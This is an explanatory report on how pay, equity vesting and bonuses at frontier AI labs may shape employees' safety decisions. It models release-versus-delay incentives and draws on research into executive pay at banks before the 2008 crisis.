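# How pay, equity and milestone bonuses affect the safety choices of staff in frontier AI labs

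## How frontier AI labs pay their technical staff

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which became part of SpaceX in 2026. Their researchers and engineers earn high salaries, but at OpenAI and Anthropic most of their pay is equity, meaning shares, options or other claims whose value depends on the company's value. Some staff also receive bonuses for joining, staying or reaching a target.

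Technical staff at frontier AI labs make safety-relevant choices, meaning individual decisions that change the chance that an AI model does harm, such as running another test, reporting a bad result, approving a release, objecting or resigning. If delaying a release lowers the company's value, employees who hold equity lose wealth, so their pay could bias their choices. Economists have studied this possibility for decades in banks and other industries. There is little direct evidence from AI labs, and it consists mostly of single cases. Even the basic facts about pay come partly from company filings and partly from anonymous sources in news reports.

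### Forms of pay

A salary is cash paid at regular intervals, and it doesn't depend on when a model ships. A signing bonus is a one-off payment for joining, and employers commonly ask for it back if the new hire leaves within the first year. A retention bonus is cash or stock that an existing employee receives for staying until a stated date. A milestone bonus is paid only if the company, a team or a product reaches a stated target.

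Good and bad news affect the value of different forms of equity differently. A share is a piece of the company. A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise to deliver one share once the employee has met certain conditions. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price. If S is the current share price and K is the exercise price, a share is worth S, and so is an RSU once its conditions are met. Exercising an option yields S − K when S is above K, and nothing otherwise.

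If the share price is $50, an RSU is worth $50 and an option with an exercise price of $25 is worth $25. If the share rises to $75, the RSU's value rises by 50% and the option's doubles. If the share falls to $20, the RSU is still worth $20, but the option is worth nothing if it has to be exercised that day. The option holder owes nothing, though, and loses nothing more if the share falls to $5.

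The conditions on an award matter as much as its form. *executive compensation*, the law firm Cooley's model text for listing documents, covers restricted stock units (RSUs) and options with service-based, performance-based and market-based conditions. A service-based condition requires the employee to stay for a set time. The other two require a target to be met, which for a market-based condition is usually a share price.

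Until it restructured in October 2025, OpenAI was a business controlled by a nonprofit, with a cap on what investors could earn. It gave staff its own instrument, profit participation units, instead of ordinary stock. Each unit was a claim on part of future profits. The units vested over time, and staff could sell them in company-arranged sales at a price that followed investors' valuation of OpenAI, so they worked much like shares for the holder. The restructuring gave the company conventional stock.

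### One grant, year by year

Vesting is the schedule by which employees gain ownership of the equity they are granted. A cliff is the minimum time they must stay in the job before any of it vests. Forfeiture is the loss of equity on leaving or dismissal, and it normally applies only to the unvested part. According to Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, the standard start-up pattern is a four-year schedule with a one-year cliff, so a quarter of the grant vests at once after twelve months. The rest typically vests monthly.

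Suppose a lab hires an engineer and grants her 48,000 RSUs when shares are worth $25 each. Her offer letter would list the grant at $1.2 million, or $300,000 a year over four years. The engineer and the share prices are invented, and the table is calculated as if she sells none of her shares.

| Time in the job | Share price | Vested units | Worth of vested units | Unvested units | Lost by leaving that day |
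| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 months | $40 | 0 | $0 | 48,000 | $1,920,000 |
| 1 year | $40 | 12,000 | $480,000 | 36,000 | $1,440,000 |
| 2 years | $60 | 24,000 | $1,440,000 | 24,000 | $1,440,000 |
| 3 years | $45 | 36,000 | $1,620,000 | 12,000 | $540,000 |
| 4 years | $80 | 48,000 | $3,840,000 | 0 | $0 |

For example, an employee might have a grant of 48,000 units that vests over four years. One month before her first anniversary, none of it has vested, and she would lose it all by resigning. At the anniversary, 12,000 units vest, and another 1,000 vest each month after that. During the second year, the number of unvested units falls by a third but the price rises by half, so the value she would forfeit by leaving is the same at the end of the year as at the start. In the third year the price drops, reducing the value of both her unvested and her vested units. By the end of the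 fourth year the whole grant has vested, and she would forfeit none of it by leaving. Many companies add a new grant each year with its own schedule, so that a valued employee always has something unvested.

If the units in the table were options with an exercise price of $25, each would be worth $25 less. Her vested holding after three years would be worth $720,000 instead of $1,620,000. This lower value is one reason companies usually grant more options than they would RSUs. Leaving is also harder for option holders, because many companies give departing employees only a few months to exercise vested options, and doing so takes cash for the exercise price and often for tax.

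### OpenAI

The best-known figure for OpenAI comes from data the company shared with investors, not from a filing. According to TechSpot's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of that data, stock-based pay in 2025 averaged about $1.5 million per worker across a staff of about 4,000. That is seven times Google's inflation-adjusted figure for 2003, the year before it listed, and 34 times the typical level at 18 other large technology companies before their listings. OpenAI declined to comment.

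Two checks support the leaked average of $1.5 million. First, TechSpot also reports a projection that such pay would consume 46% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025. *OpenAI’s financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses* (Edwards, 2026) gives revenue of $13 billion, and 46% of that is about $6 billion, which matches $1.5 million times 4,000. The second check carries more weight because it uses a public filing, while the first relies on leaked or privately shared documents. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports from the British subsidiary's accounts that it had an average of 110 employees that year and staff costs of £258 million. BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year* divides nearly all of that into £87 million of salaries and £168 million of shares. Per person, that is roughly £790,000 in salary and £1.5 million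 in shares (about $2 million at 2025 exchange rates). The average for salary and shares together had been £1.1 million the year before. The British office may not be typical of the company, but its accounts make the leaked average credible.

OpenAI changed both the amounts and the terms of its pay in 2025. Meta had hired away more than 20 of its employees, including Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, and in August OpenAI responded with one-time retention bonuses, some worth millions, according to TechSpot. Later that year it removed its vesting cliff. TechSpot says the cliff had been six months and Walker says a year; they could both be right if OpenAI shortened the cliff before removing it. According to Walker, OpenAI now worries more about missing out on a good researcher than about one leaving after six months with a considerable sum. OpenAI's equity is also far easier to sell than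 an ordinary start-up's.

Without a vesting cliff, the hypothetical engineer who resigned after eleven months would keep 11,000 units, worth $440,000, instead of none. A new hire at OpenAI who dislikes what she finds there can therefore leave now and forfeit less money. Nobody has published evidence on whether any new hire has behaved differently because of the change.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's pay is the best documented of any lab because listing on the stock exchange required the company to disclose it. Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26, 2026, amended it in early November, and closed the offering on November 20 at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Employees may hold options, restricted stock units, shares or a combination, depending on their role, tenure and grant documents, according to *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (Aspiriant, 2026), a financial adviser's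 brochure for the company's staff.

Anthropic's personnel expenses in the first half of 2026 were $3.152 billion, nearly six times the figure a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Stock-based pay rose by $1.9 billion, nearly three-quarters of the total increase of about $2.6 billion, while cash pay rose by $510 million. Personnel expenses in the third quarter were another $1.7 billion, which Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculates as $106,920 per employee per month. Stock made up $1.1 billion of that, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*, a Chinese report on the amended filing. For 5,300 employees, the annualized average is about $830,000 per person in stock and $450,000 in everything else, including benefits and payroll taxes. The true averages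 are probably somewhat higher, because the staff was growing and this calculation uses the headcount at the end of the quarter. The averages also cover the whole company, from sales to research.

When the shares began trading, Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, relayed reports of a far larger number, a combined employee windfall of $232 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) gives the calculation behind it. Anthropic's final prospectus lists about 1.77 billion shares under outstanding options and 1.03 billion under RSUs. At $83 each, they come to $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million per employee.

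The RSUs, worth about $85 billion at the offer price, had not met their service condition on November 19. Their holders still had to stay to receive them, so "windfall" is the wrong word for much of this. The options have an average exercise price of $2.91, which takes about $5 billion off the total before tax. EconoTimes points out that the prospectus gives only totals and not who holds them, so the average does not show what any individual has.

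The $830,000 a year and the $43.9 million per person differ because accountants value an award on the day the company grants it and spread that cost over the vesting period, without adding later rises in the share price. An option with an exercise price of $2.91 may have cost the company little on paper and still bring its holder $80 a share. An exercise price that low also suggests that most of the options date from when Anthropic was worth a small fraction of its present value, and that the largest gains therefore belong to people who joined early.

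Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least 82% of those working there in September 2026 had joined within the previous 21 months. If their grants follow the usual four-year schedule, no more than about 44% of their first grants had vested by then. A typical Anthropic employee in late 2026 therefore probably had more unvested equity than vested. Those with vested equity had already had chances to sell some of it. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) puts share sales by staff at OpenAI and Anthropic at $14 billion.

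### Meta's offers, and the other labs

In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to recruit researchers from its rivals, and the sums reported then still shape what outsiders think AI researchers earn. Few of those sums are confirmed. *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) collects the main ones. Packages reportedly reached $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year for some. The figure for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on AI models, was reportedly more than $200 million. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but he was a competitor describing offers he had not made, and other reports disputed that they included signing bonuses at all. The firmest large sum is the $14.3 billion that Meta invested in Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr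 Wang, joined Meta as part of the deal, but that money bought a stake in the company and does not measure Wang's pay.

The largest rumored pay package shows how reports can exaggerate these figures. Kabir describes Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, without naming him, as a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, as relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), Tulloch turned down the offer, which could have reached $1.5 billion only if he had received the highest bonuses and Meta's shares had performed extremely well. He joined some months later on terms that Meta has not disclosed.

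Ordinary researchers at Meta earn far less than its star recruits. Lutz gives base salaries of up to $440,000 for research engineers and a median of around $400,000 a year for research scientists. Stock and bonuses can double or triple an engineer's total, according to Lutz, which would bring the best-paid engineer to roughly $0.9 million to $1.3 million a year. The top reported package works out at $75 million a year, some sixty to eighty times as much. Lutz also says that stock grants for star recruits often vest immediately. If so, these recruits would forfeit less by leaving, relative to their pay, than a colleague halfway through a normal four-year grant.

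Google DeepMind and xAI publish less about how they pay their staff. Google DeepMind's staff receive stock units in its parent company, Alphabet, and can sell the shares on the open market once they vest. Researchers at xAI now hold equity in its parent company, SpaceX. Alphabet reports stock pay only for the whole group, and neither parent publishes what its AI researchers earn.

Nearly all of the value of OpenAI and Anthropic depends on their models, whereas Alphabet's value rests largely on advertising and cloud computing, Meta's on advertising, and SpaceX's partly on rockets and satellite internet. In principle, the release of one model should therefore change an employee's wealth more at OpenAI and Anthropic than at the labs inside the other three companies, even if the equity grants are equally generous.

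### The choices staff face, and who makes them

Pay can affect the chance of harm only by affecting what employees decide. Staff make similar decisions at each lab, although titles and committees differ.

| Choice | Who makes it |
| --- | --- |
| Run another test, or call the testing finished | Risk evaluators and their team leads |
| Add a safeguard before launch, or ship without it | Engineers who train and deploy the model |
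| Report a bad result in full, soften it or leave it out | The person who ran the test, then each manager who summarizes it |
| Recommend for or against a release | Heads of safety teams and internal review groups |
| Approve, delay or cancel a release | The chief executive and a few senior officers, under the board |
| Object inside the company, take the matter outside, or stay silent | Any employee |
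| Stay or resign | Any employee |

A risk evaluator is an employee who tests models for danger or helps decide whether the company may build or release them. Evaluators produce the evidence, but under the labs' own policies, more senior people make the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation, the company's leadership decided, and a board committee had oversight. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision together, and staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously.

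How much a person's pay matters for safety depends partly on their pivotal probability, the chance that their choice changes what the company does. This is close to one for a chief executive deciding on a release and may be close to zero for an engineer who objects in a meeting. An evaluator's recommendation competes with many others, and her managers can overrule it. But if she alone ran a certain test and leaves out an ambiguous result, nobody above her can act on it, so on that narrow point she may be as decisive as the chief executive. No one has measured this at an AI lab, but the reasoning suggests that the pay of fairly junior staff deserves as much attention as the nine-figure offers.

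Anthropic's staff also have a collective say in how the company is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, run by trustees with no financial stake in the company, which generally has the authority to elect a majority of the board. The co-founders hold, through a single special share, 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, though not on the directors whom the trust elects. Other employees receive a separate class of stock that can vote only on certain limited matters and has no economic rights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the provisions as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that reading is right, people who own a great deal of equity can override the one body whose members own none. Each employee's vote has little effect by itself, but pay would push many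 of them to vote the same way.

Resignations are the staff decisions that outsiders can see most easily, but they are also the hardest to interpret. 凤凰网 reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, fearing that the company and its competitors were racing to build a technology they might not be able to control. Andrew Tulloch announced his departure from Meta the next day. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had waited until the company launched its new models and its assistant, Muse. Meta has not disclosed his terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether he was waiting for an award to vest or wanted to see the work finished.

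## How an equity stake changes the choice between releasing and delaying

Suppose a lab has finished a new model and must either release it now or test it for some months more. Someone with a say in the decision holds equity worth W. Delay would lower the value of that equity by a fraction d, because customers would go to rivals or investors would expect slower growth. Releasing now instead of testing further would raise the probability of a serious accident by p, and an accident would lower the equity's value by a fraction L.

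Delay costs the holder dW for certain, and release costs pLW on average. The holder's gain from release is the difference:

W(d − pL)

Suppose W = $10 million, d = 3%, p = 1% and L = 50%. Delay costs the holder $300,000, while release has an expected cost of 1% of $5 million, or $50,000. On average, the holder is $250,000 better off if the company releases. These inputs, like those in the examples that follow, are illustrative and not estimates for any lab. Mowshowitz provides a rough check on d, reporting that prediction markets marked Anthropic down by about 4% on news that its quarterly revenue growth had slowed to 45%. The news was about slower growth rather than a postponed model, and traders had expected some of the slowdown, but the drop suggests that commercial news can move a lab's value by a few percent.

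The size of the stake, W, doesn't affect whether the result is positive or negative. Releasing pays more than delaying whenever p is below d/L, which is 6% here, whether the stake is $100,000 or $1 billion. W determines how much money a holder who thinks the release is wrong would give up by stopping it, which is $2,500 with the smaller stake and $25 million with the larger one. Halving everyone's equity would therefore not change which choice pays each holder more, but it would halve the amount they give up by acting against their financial interest.

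When W = 0, money no longer affects the choice. Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic after four months, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his equity vested and so no longer gained from a higher valuation.

### The chance of being decisive

The $250,000 figure applies only if the holder decides alone. Otherwise, the expected gain from pressing for release is $250,000 multiplied by the pivotal probability, π. If π is 1 in 100, the expected gain is $2,500. The table uses the same d, p and L as before and varies the other two inputs.

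| Person | Equity (W) | Pivotal probability (π) | Expected gain from pressing for release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive who decides alone | $1 billion | 1 | $25,000,000 |
| Head of a safety team | $20 million | 1 in 10 | $50,000 |
| Evaluator who alone ran a key test | $2 million | 1 in 10 | $5,000 |
| Engineer who speaks in a meeting | $2 million | 1 in 1,000 | $50 |

The direct incentive in the formula is strong for leaders and weak for most staff. Fifty dollars will not keep a well-paid engineer quiet, though she might stay quiet because she cares about her manager's opinion of her or fears losing unvested equity if she falls out with the company. Those pressures are separate from the incentive in the formula. The evaluator falls in between, and her $5,000 would be far larger if leaving out one bad result were enough to decide whether the lab releases or delays.

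Staff acting together can change an outcome that none of them could change alone. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, large numbers of employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within days. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains the episode partly by employees' equity. Outside investors were pulling out of a planned purchase of employees' shares, and a sale that closed the following February valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The chapter describes this explanation as speculative. Loyalty to Altman or fear for the company would have produced the same threat. Equity also gave each person only a tiny reason to join, since one more name changed little. But joining had little downside, and nearly everyone had a financial interest in the same outcome.

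### Conscience when one voice counts for little

A low pivotal probability reduces the money at stake in a person's choice, but it weakens their moral motive only if that motive depends on changing the outcome. Some people want to do the right thing whether or not it changes the outcome, so for them the moral motive becomes stronger relative to the financial one. *Moral Bias in Large Elections* (Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni, 2009) bases a theory of voting on this idea. In a large electorate, a single vote almost never decides the result, so people give up almost no expected money by voting against their financial interest, and the option they consider more moral does better than it would in a small group. The paper's experiments fit the theory. By this reasoning, the engineer in the table should be freer to object than the chief executive.

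Falk and Szech (2017) found the opposite pattern in an experiment with mice, reported in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*. They offered 124 people a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy mouse, and 46.0% took the money. Another 128 people chose in groups of eight, where all eight mice would die if any member took the money. Of these, 58.6% took it, and every group lost all its mice. People who thought their own choice was more likely to matter chose to kill less often. When a donation to a children's cancer charity replaced the mice, 39.7% of people took the cash when choosing alone and 58.3% did in groups. The share reached 72.1% when group members chose in turn and knew the earlier choices. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) report the same main effect in the published version of the mouse study.

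The two results are compatible because each participant in the mouse experiment received the €10 whatever the other seven did. Being in a group therefore reduced the guilt but not the payment. An equity holder gains from a release only if the company goes ahead, so a low π reduces that gain too. If her guilt depends only on outcomes, π reduces the gain and the guilt equally, and she should choose as she would if deciding alone.

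A personal bonus for shipping on time, or a manager's goodwill, is more like the €10, because an employee who goes along with a launch receives it even if her objection would have changed nothing. The mouse experiment is therefore the better guide to such rewards. Neither study involved AI staff or sums close to a lab's equity grants, so applying their results to labs is an inference.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that shareholders follow their conscience only as far as they feel responsible for the result. A small shareholder may then accept a takeover bid from a buyer she expects to do harm, because her few shares won't decide whether it succeeds. Not everyone reasons this way, since about 18% of the people in Falk and Szech's groups who put their chance of affecting the outcome at exactly zero still refused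 the money.

### Harm that never reaches the share price

The calculation so far counts only the damage an accident does to the company's value, but people outside the company may lose much more. Suppose the company is worth $100 billion. With the same d, p and L, delay costs its owners $3 billion and release costs them $0.5 billion on average, so release is better for them by $2.5 billion. Suppose the accident would also do $1 trillion of damage to outsiders, none of which the company pays for. At a probability of 1%, that adds $10 billion to the expected cost of release. Release is then $7.5 billion worse than delay when everyone's losses are counted, but the shareholders' own expected losses are unchanged, so they still prefer release.

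Delay also hurts outsiders who would have used the model during those months. If having it then were worth $8 billion to them, release would again be slightly better. The share price reflects only part of that benefit, just as it reflects only part of the harm. The example shows that an equity holder can judge correctly which choice is better for her and still be wrong about which is better for everyone, and that this error grows with the size of the possible accident. It does not establish that labs release too early, because the benefits missing from the share price may outweigh the missing harms.

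L cannot exceed 100%, because shareholders can lose no more than the full value of their shares. With d at 3% and p at 1%, the risk of an accident that wiped out the company would cost the holder $100,000 on average, while delay would cost her $300,000. At these values, no accident would be severe enough to make delay the better financial choice for her.

Economists call a party that cannot pay for all the harm it may cause "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how such parties behave. Someone with $30,000 who faces a liability of $100,000 treats it as a liability of $30,000. Suppose a precaution costs $5,000 and removes a 10% chance of the accident. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents $10,000 of expected harm, but it saves the person responsible only $3,000. Shavell's large-scale example is a power company with $100 million of assets considering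 a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Such a company may build the plant when it should not and then spend too little on safety.

Shavell also found that the effect of limited assets depends on the legal rule. If injurers must pay for every accident they cause, those with few enough assets take no care, and among the rest, care rises with the assets they could lose. If they are liable only when careless, taking proper care frees them from liability, so some will take it even though they could not pay in full.

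Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, applies the argument to AI companies and proposes that they cover one another's excess damages. He cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to list its shares. That would cover roughly one Katrina or less than 1% of the pandemic's cost. A company can also sell shares, but probably not easily just after causing a disaster. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

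Smaller harms can leave the share price unchanged for a different reason, which is that nobody makes the company pay for them. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing counts job losses and rogue agents only as possible costs to Anthropic. He contrasts it with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam, which includes a doctor in Poland whose skills declined from relying on an algorithm and people in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection system wrongly flagged. Those cases did not arise from Anthropic's products, but they show that real harm to people can be too scattered or too hard to trace to affect any company's value.

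Anthropic's legal form addresses part of this gap. According to its registration statement, Anthropic must, as a public benefit corporation, balance stockholders' financial interests with its stated public purpose and the interests of people "materially affected by our conduct." That duty can change how directors decide, but it does not make the value of an employee's shares reflect harm to outsiders.

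### Why an option holder may prefer a gamble

Options distort the choice further because their value cannot fall below zero. Suppose the share price is $50 and will stay there if the company delays. If the company releases, the price has a 95% chance of rising to $52 and a 5% chance of falling to $12 because of an accident. The average outcome is 0.95 × $52 + 0.05 × $12 = $50, so a shareholder who cares only about averages is indifferent. The table shows the same gamble for three people with options, assuming each can exercise only immediately afterward.

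| Holding | Worth after delay | Worth if release goes well | Worth after an accident | Average worth after release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One share | $50 | $52 | $12 | $50.00 |
| Option with exercise price $3 | $47 | $49 | $9 | $47.00 |
| Option with exercise price $25 | $25 | $27 | $0 | $25.65 |
| Option with exercise price $50 | $0 | $2 | $0 | $1.90 |

The person with the $50 option can gain from the release but can't lose. She would still want it if the chance of an accident were 10%, although shareholders would then lose $2 a share on average. At 10%, the holder of the $25 option would switch to delay, because she has $25 at risk and would have only $24.30 on average after release. An option with years left to run is worth something even when the share price equals the exercise price, so in practice the incentive to gamble is weaker than in the table, but it has the same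 direction.

Like the shareholder, the holder of the $3 option is indifferent, and many people at Anthropic are in a similar position. The average exercise price of Anthropic's outstanding options is so low that the shares would have to lose nearly all their value before the floor protected the holder of an average option. For long-serving staff, these options therefore behave almost exactly like shares. The preference for gambles should be strongest among people with recent options, because companies usually set the exercise price at the share's value on the day of the grant. Restricted stock units do not create this preference.

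### A fortune in one company

The calculations above treat a 1% chance of losing $5 million as no worse than a certain loss of $50,000. Most people would consider the 1% chance worse, especially if the $5 million was half of all they had. Economists call this risk aversion, and it works against the effect of options.

One common way to model risk aversion is to assume that each halving of a person's wealth hurts equally, whether it takes her from $10 million to $5 million or from $2 million to $1 million. Suppose a holder has $10 million in company equity and $1 million elsewhere, and delay costs her $300,000 as before. If an accident would halve the equity, she prefers release as long as the chance of an accident is below about 4.6%, compared with 6% for someone who cares only about expected wealth. If an accident would destroy the equity, her limit is about 1.2%, compared with 3%. Someone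 with the same $10 million stake and $90 million elsewhere would accept up to about 2.9% in that second case. Concentrating wealth in one company can therefore make a holder considerably more cautious, though she would still choose release at the 1% accident risk in the main example.

NBER's *Stock Options for Undiversified Executives*, a summary of research by Brian Hall and Kevin Murphy, reports that executives who cannot sell or hedge their options, and whose wealth depends heavily on one company, value those options at less than they cost the company to grant. Hall and Murphy add in *The Trouble with Stock Options* that options are often an inefficient way to motivate staff, particularly below the top level. According to *Can Employee Stock Options Contribute to Less Risk-Taking* (2019), several theoretical papers argue that accumulating options can make a manager avoid risk, because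 they tie more of her wealth to one firm. Theory alone cannot settle whether options make managers take more or less risk, so economists have looked for the answer in data from banks and other listed companies.

This caution lasts only while wealth is concentrated in equity. If the holder in the example sells half of her equity and keeps the cash, the highest chance she will accept of losing all the rest rises from about 1.2% to about 2.3%. The sale also reduces her conflict of interest, because half as much of her money depends on the decision.

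Risk aversion protects the public only if the equity holder regards delay as the safe choice. In a close race, delay is also risky because a rival may take the market. Suppose delay brings a 6% chance of losing half the company's value rather than a certain loss. The average loss is still 3%, but the holder is now comparing two chances of the same loss, so she should choose the smaller one, however much she dislikes risk. The highest risk she should accept from release returns to 6%.

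### The case that equity makes staff careful

There is a serious argument that equity promotes safety. A bad accident can bring lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers, all of which cost shareholders money. In the model, the holder gains from delay whenever pL is greater than d. Suppose one more week of testing would cost 0.1% of the company's value and remove the same 1% chance of losing half of it. For an employee with a $10 million stake, the week would cost $10,000 and avoid an expected loss of $50,000. She would gain $40,000 on average from the delay, which gives her a financial reason to ask for it that an employee without equity doesn't have.

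The argument holds best for cheap precautions against accidents that would certainly cost the company money, such as a data leak or a faulty product that drives away customers. But some precautions are expensive, and restraint can cost a company money even when no accident is likely. Nolan describes how Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded that he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and according to the prospectus, the dispute could also put off other customers. A shareholder with no view on surveillance or weapons would have had a financial reason to oppose the refusal.

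If testing removes a 1% chance of the accident at the $100 billion company, its owners gain from delaying release as long as the delay costs less than 0.5% of the company's value. Counting the $1 trillion of harm to outsiders, and leaving aside what users lose by waiting, delay is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 10.5%. If it costs between 0.5% and 10.5%, someone who acts to protect the value of her equity will release a model that she ought to hold back. The size of that range depends almost entirely on how much harm falls outside the company, so the argument that equity encourages caution is weakest for the catastrophes that worry safety researchers most.

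It also depends on the holder still owning the shares when the accident happens, and on her judging p honestly. A person who stands to gain from a release may come to believe it is safer than it is. This error does her no immediate harm, and a low pivotal probability does not reduce it, so equity could distort the judgment of junior staff even if their direct incentive is only a few dollars.

W also leaves out the holder's own life. A catastrophe that killed her would make her shares irrelevant, and she has the same reason to fear it whether the company pays her in stock or in cash. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* predicts that staff on salary alone will prefer steadier choices, because they lose their jobs if the company fails and gain little if its value triples. Cash pay would remove the $250,000 reason to release, but it would not give the employee a financial reason to count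 the harm to outsiders. Whether she counted it would still depend on her conscience, the law or the company's rules.

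## What stock pay did to risk-taking in banks and other companies

Economists who study whether equity makes people bolder or more careful have mainly looked at chief executives of listed American companies, because those companies must publish what their top executives earn and own. Most of these studies measure financial risk, such as how widely a company's share price swings or how much it borrows. Very few count dangerous products, few look at ordinary staff, and none covers an AI lab.

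### Whether pay caused the 2008 crisis

The investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. James Cayne, Bear Stearns' chief executive, received $61 million for shares that had been worth $963 million at their peak in January 2007. Richard Fuld, Lehman's chief executive, held shares worth $931 million at their peak, and they became worthless. Several commentators concluded that pay could not have driven the banks' risk-taking, since nobody would knowingly gamble away so much of his own money.

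Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) objected in *The Wages of Failure* that these commentators had ignored the money the executives took out before the collapse. They used company filings to add up what the top five executives at each bank received, excluding salary, from 2000 to 2008, and compared it with the value of those executives' holdings at the start of that period. The table gives their rounded figures in millions of January 2009 dollars.

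| | Cayne | Bear Stearns top five | Fuld | Lehman top five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash bonuses | 88 | 327 | 62 | 164 |
| Net proceeds of share sales | 289 | 1,106 | 461 | 850 |
| Value left after the collapse | 12 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 388 | 1,462 | 523 | 1,014 |
| Value of holdings at the start | 360 | 798 | 301 | 601 |
| Net gain | 28 | 664 | 222 | 413 |

Both executive teams made large net gains, while investors who held their shares throughout lost most of their money. Cayne himself gained little over nine years, so his case supports the argument less than Fuld's does. Neither bank took back any bonuses when it failed, and the executives kept what they had made from selling shares. They therefore had a financial reason to favor decisions that raised profits quickly, even if those decisions made a later collapse more likely.

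Bebchuk and colleagues do not claim that this incentive changed any decision. The executives still owned large stakes at the end, so they evidently did not expect the collapse, and people who do not see a risk will take it however they are paid. The study covers only two failed banks, so it cannot show whether executives at safer banks had different incentives.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, compared the equity that chief executives of 95 American banks held at the end of 2006 with how their banks performed in the crisis. Banks whose chiefs had more at stake did worse, the opposite of what would be expected if equity made chief executives careful. Where the chief's gain from a 1% rise in the share price was one standard deviation larger, the bank's shares returned 9.6 percentage points less between July 2007 and December 2008. Its return on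 equity, which is profit relative to shareholders' capital, was 10.5 points lower. Banks that paid larger cash bonuses or gave their chiefs more options did no worse, after adjusting for differences such as bank size.

The bank chief executives lost heavily too. More than three-quarters of them reported no share sales during the crisis. On average they lost $31.5 million, about half of what their shares had been worth at the end of 2006, although the median loss was only $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that chief executives with large stakes took risks that they believed were good for shareholders but that turned out badly. Their result is a correlation. For share returns, it holds when they measure the stake in dollars, but when they measure it as a percentage of the company, the link is too weak to distinguish from chance.

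The two studies conflict less than the debate around them suggests. Cayne and Fuld had the largest stakes of the bank chiefs Fahlenbrach and Stulz examined, worth $1,062 million and $911.5 million at the end of 2006. By then each had also taken out hundreds of millions of dollars. They had reason to care about the next year's share price because they were selling shares, and about their banks' survival because of the shares they kept. Neither study can establish which reason mattered more.

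High pay and high risk can also go together because risk raises pay. Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015), in *Yesterday's Heroes*, make this argument with data on financial companies from 1992 to 2008. In their model, the expected pay that a company must offer a manager is:

u + c + ½γβ²σ²

In this formula, u is the value of the manager's best alternative, c is the cost to her of the effort the job takes, β is her share of the company's results, σ² is the variance of those results, and γ is how strongly she dislikes risk. Suppose two companies give their managers the same share, but results at one swing twice as widely. The last term is then four times as large at that company, so it has to pay more to attract the same person.

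The data fit this account. Financial companies whose shares had been riskier in earlier years later paid their top five executives more than companies of similar size and type did. Pay was 0.27 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of earlier market risk. Bear Stearns, Lehman and the insurer AIG consistently paid more than similar companies, while Wells Fargo did not. Yet executives at the riskier companies did not own larger stakes. Institutional investors also owned more of the risky, high-paying companies, which suggests that well-informed shareholders wanted the risk or at least accepted it.

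Cheng and colleagues do not rule out an effect of pay on risk, because earlier risk may have resulted from earlier pay. But their work means that generous pay at a risky company is weak evidence that pay made the company risky. The same caution applies to AI labs' large equity grants, whose future value is highly uncertain.

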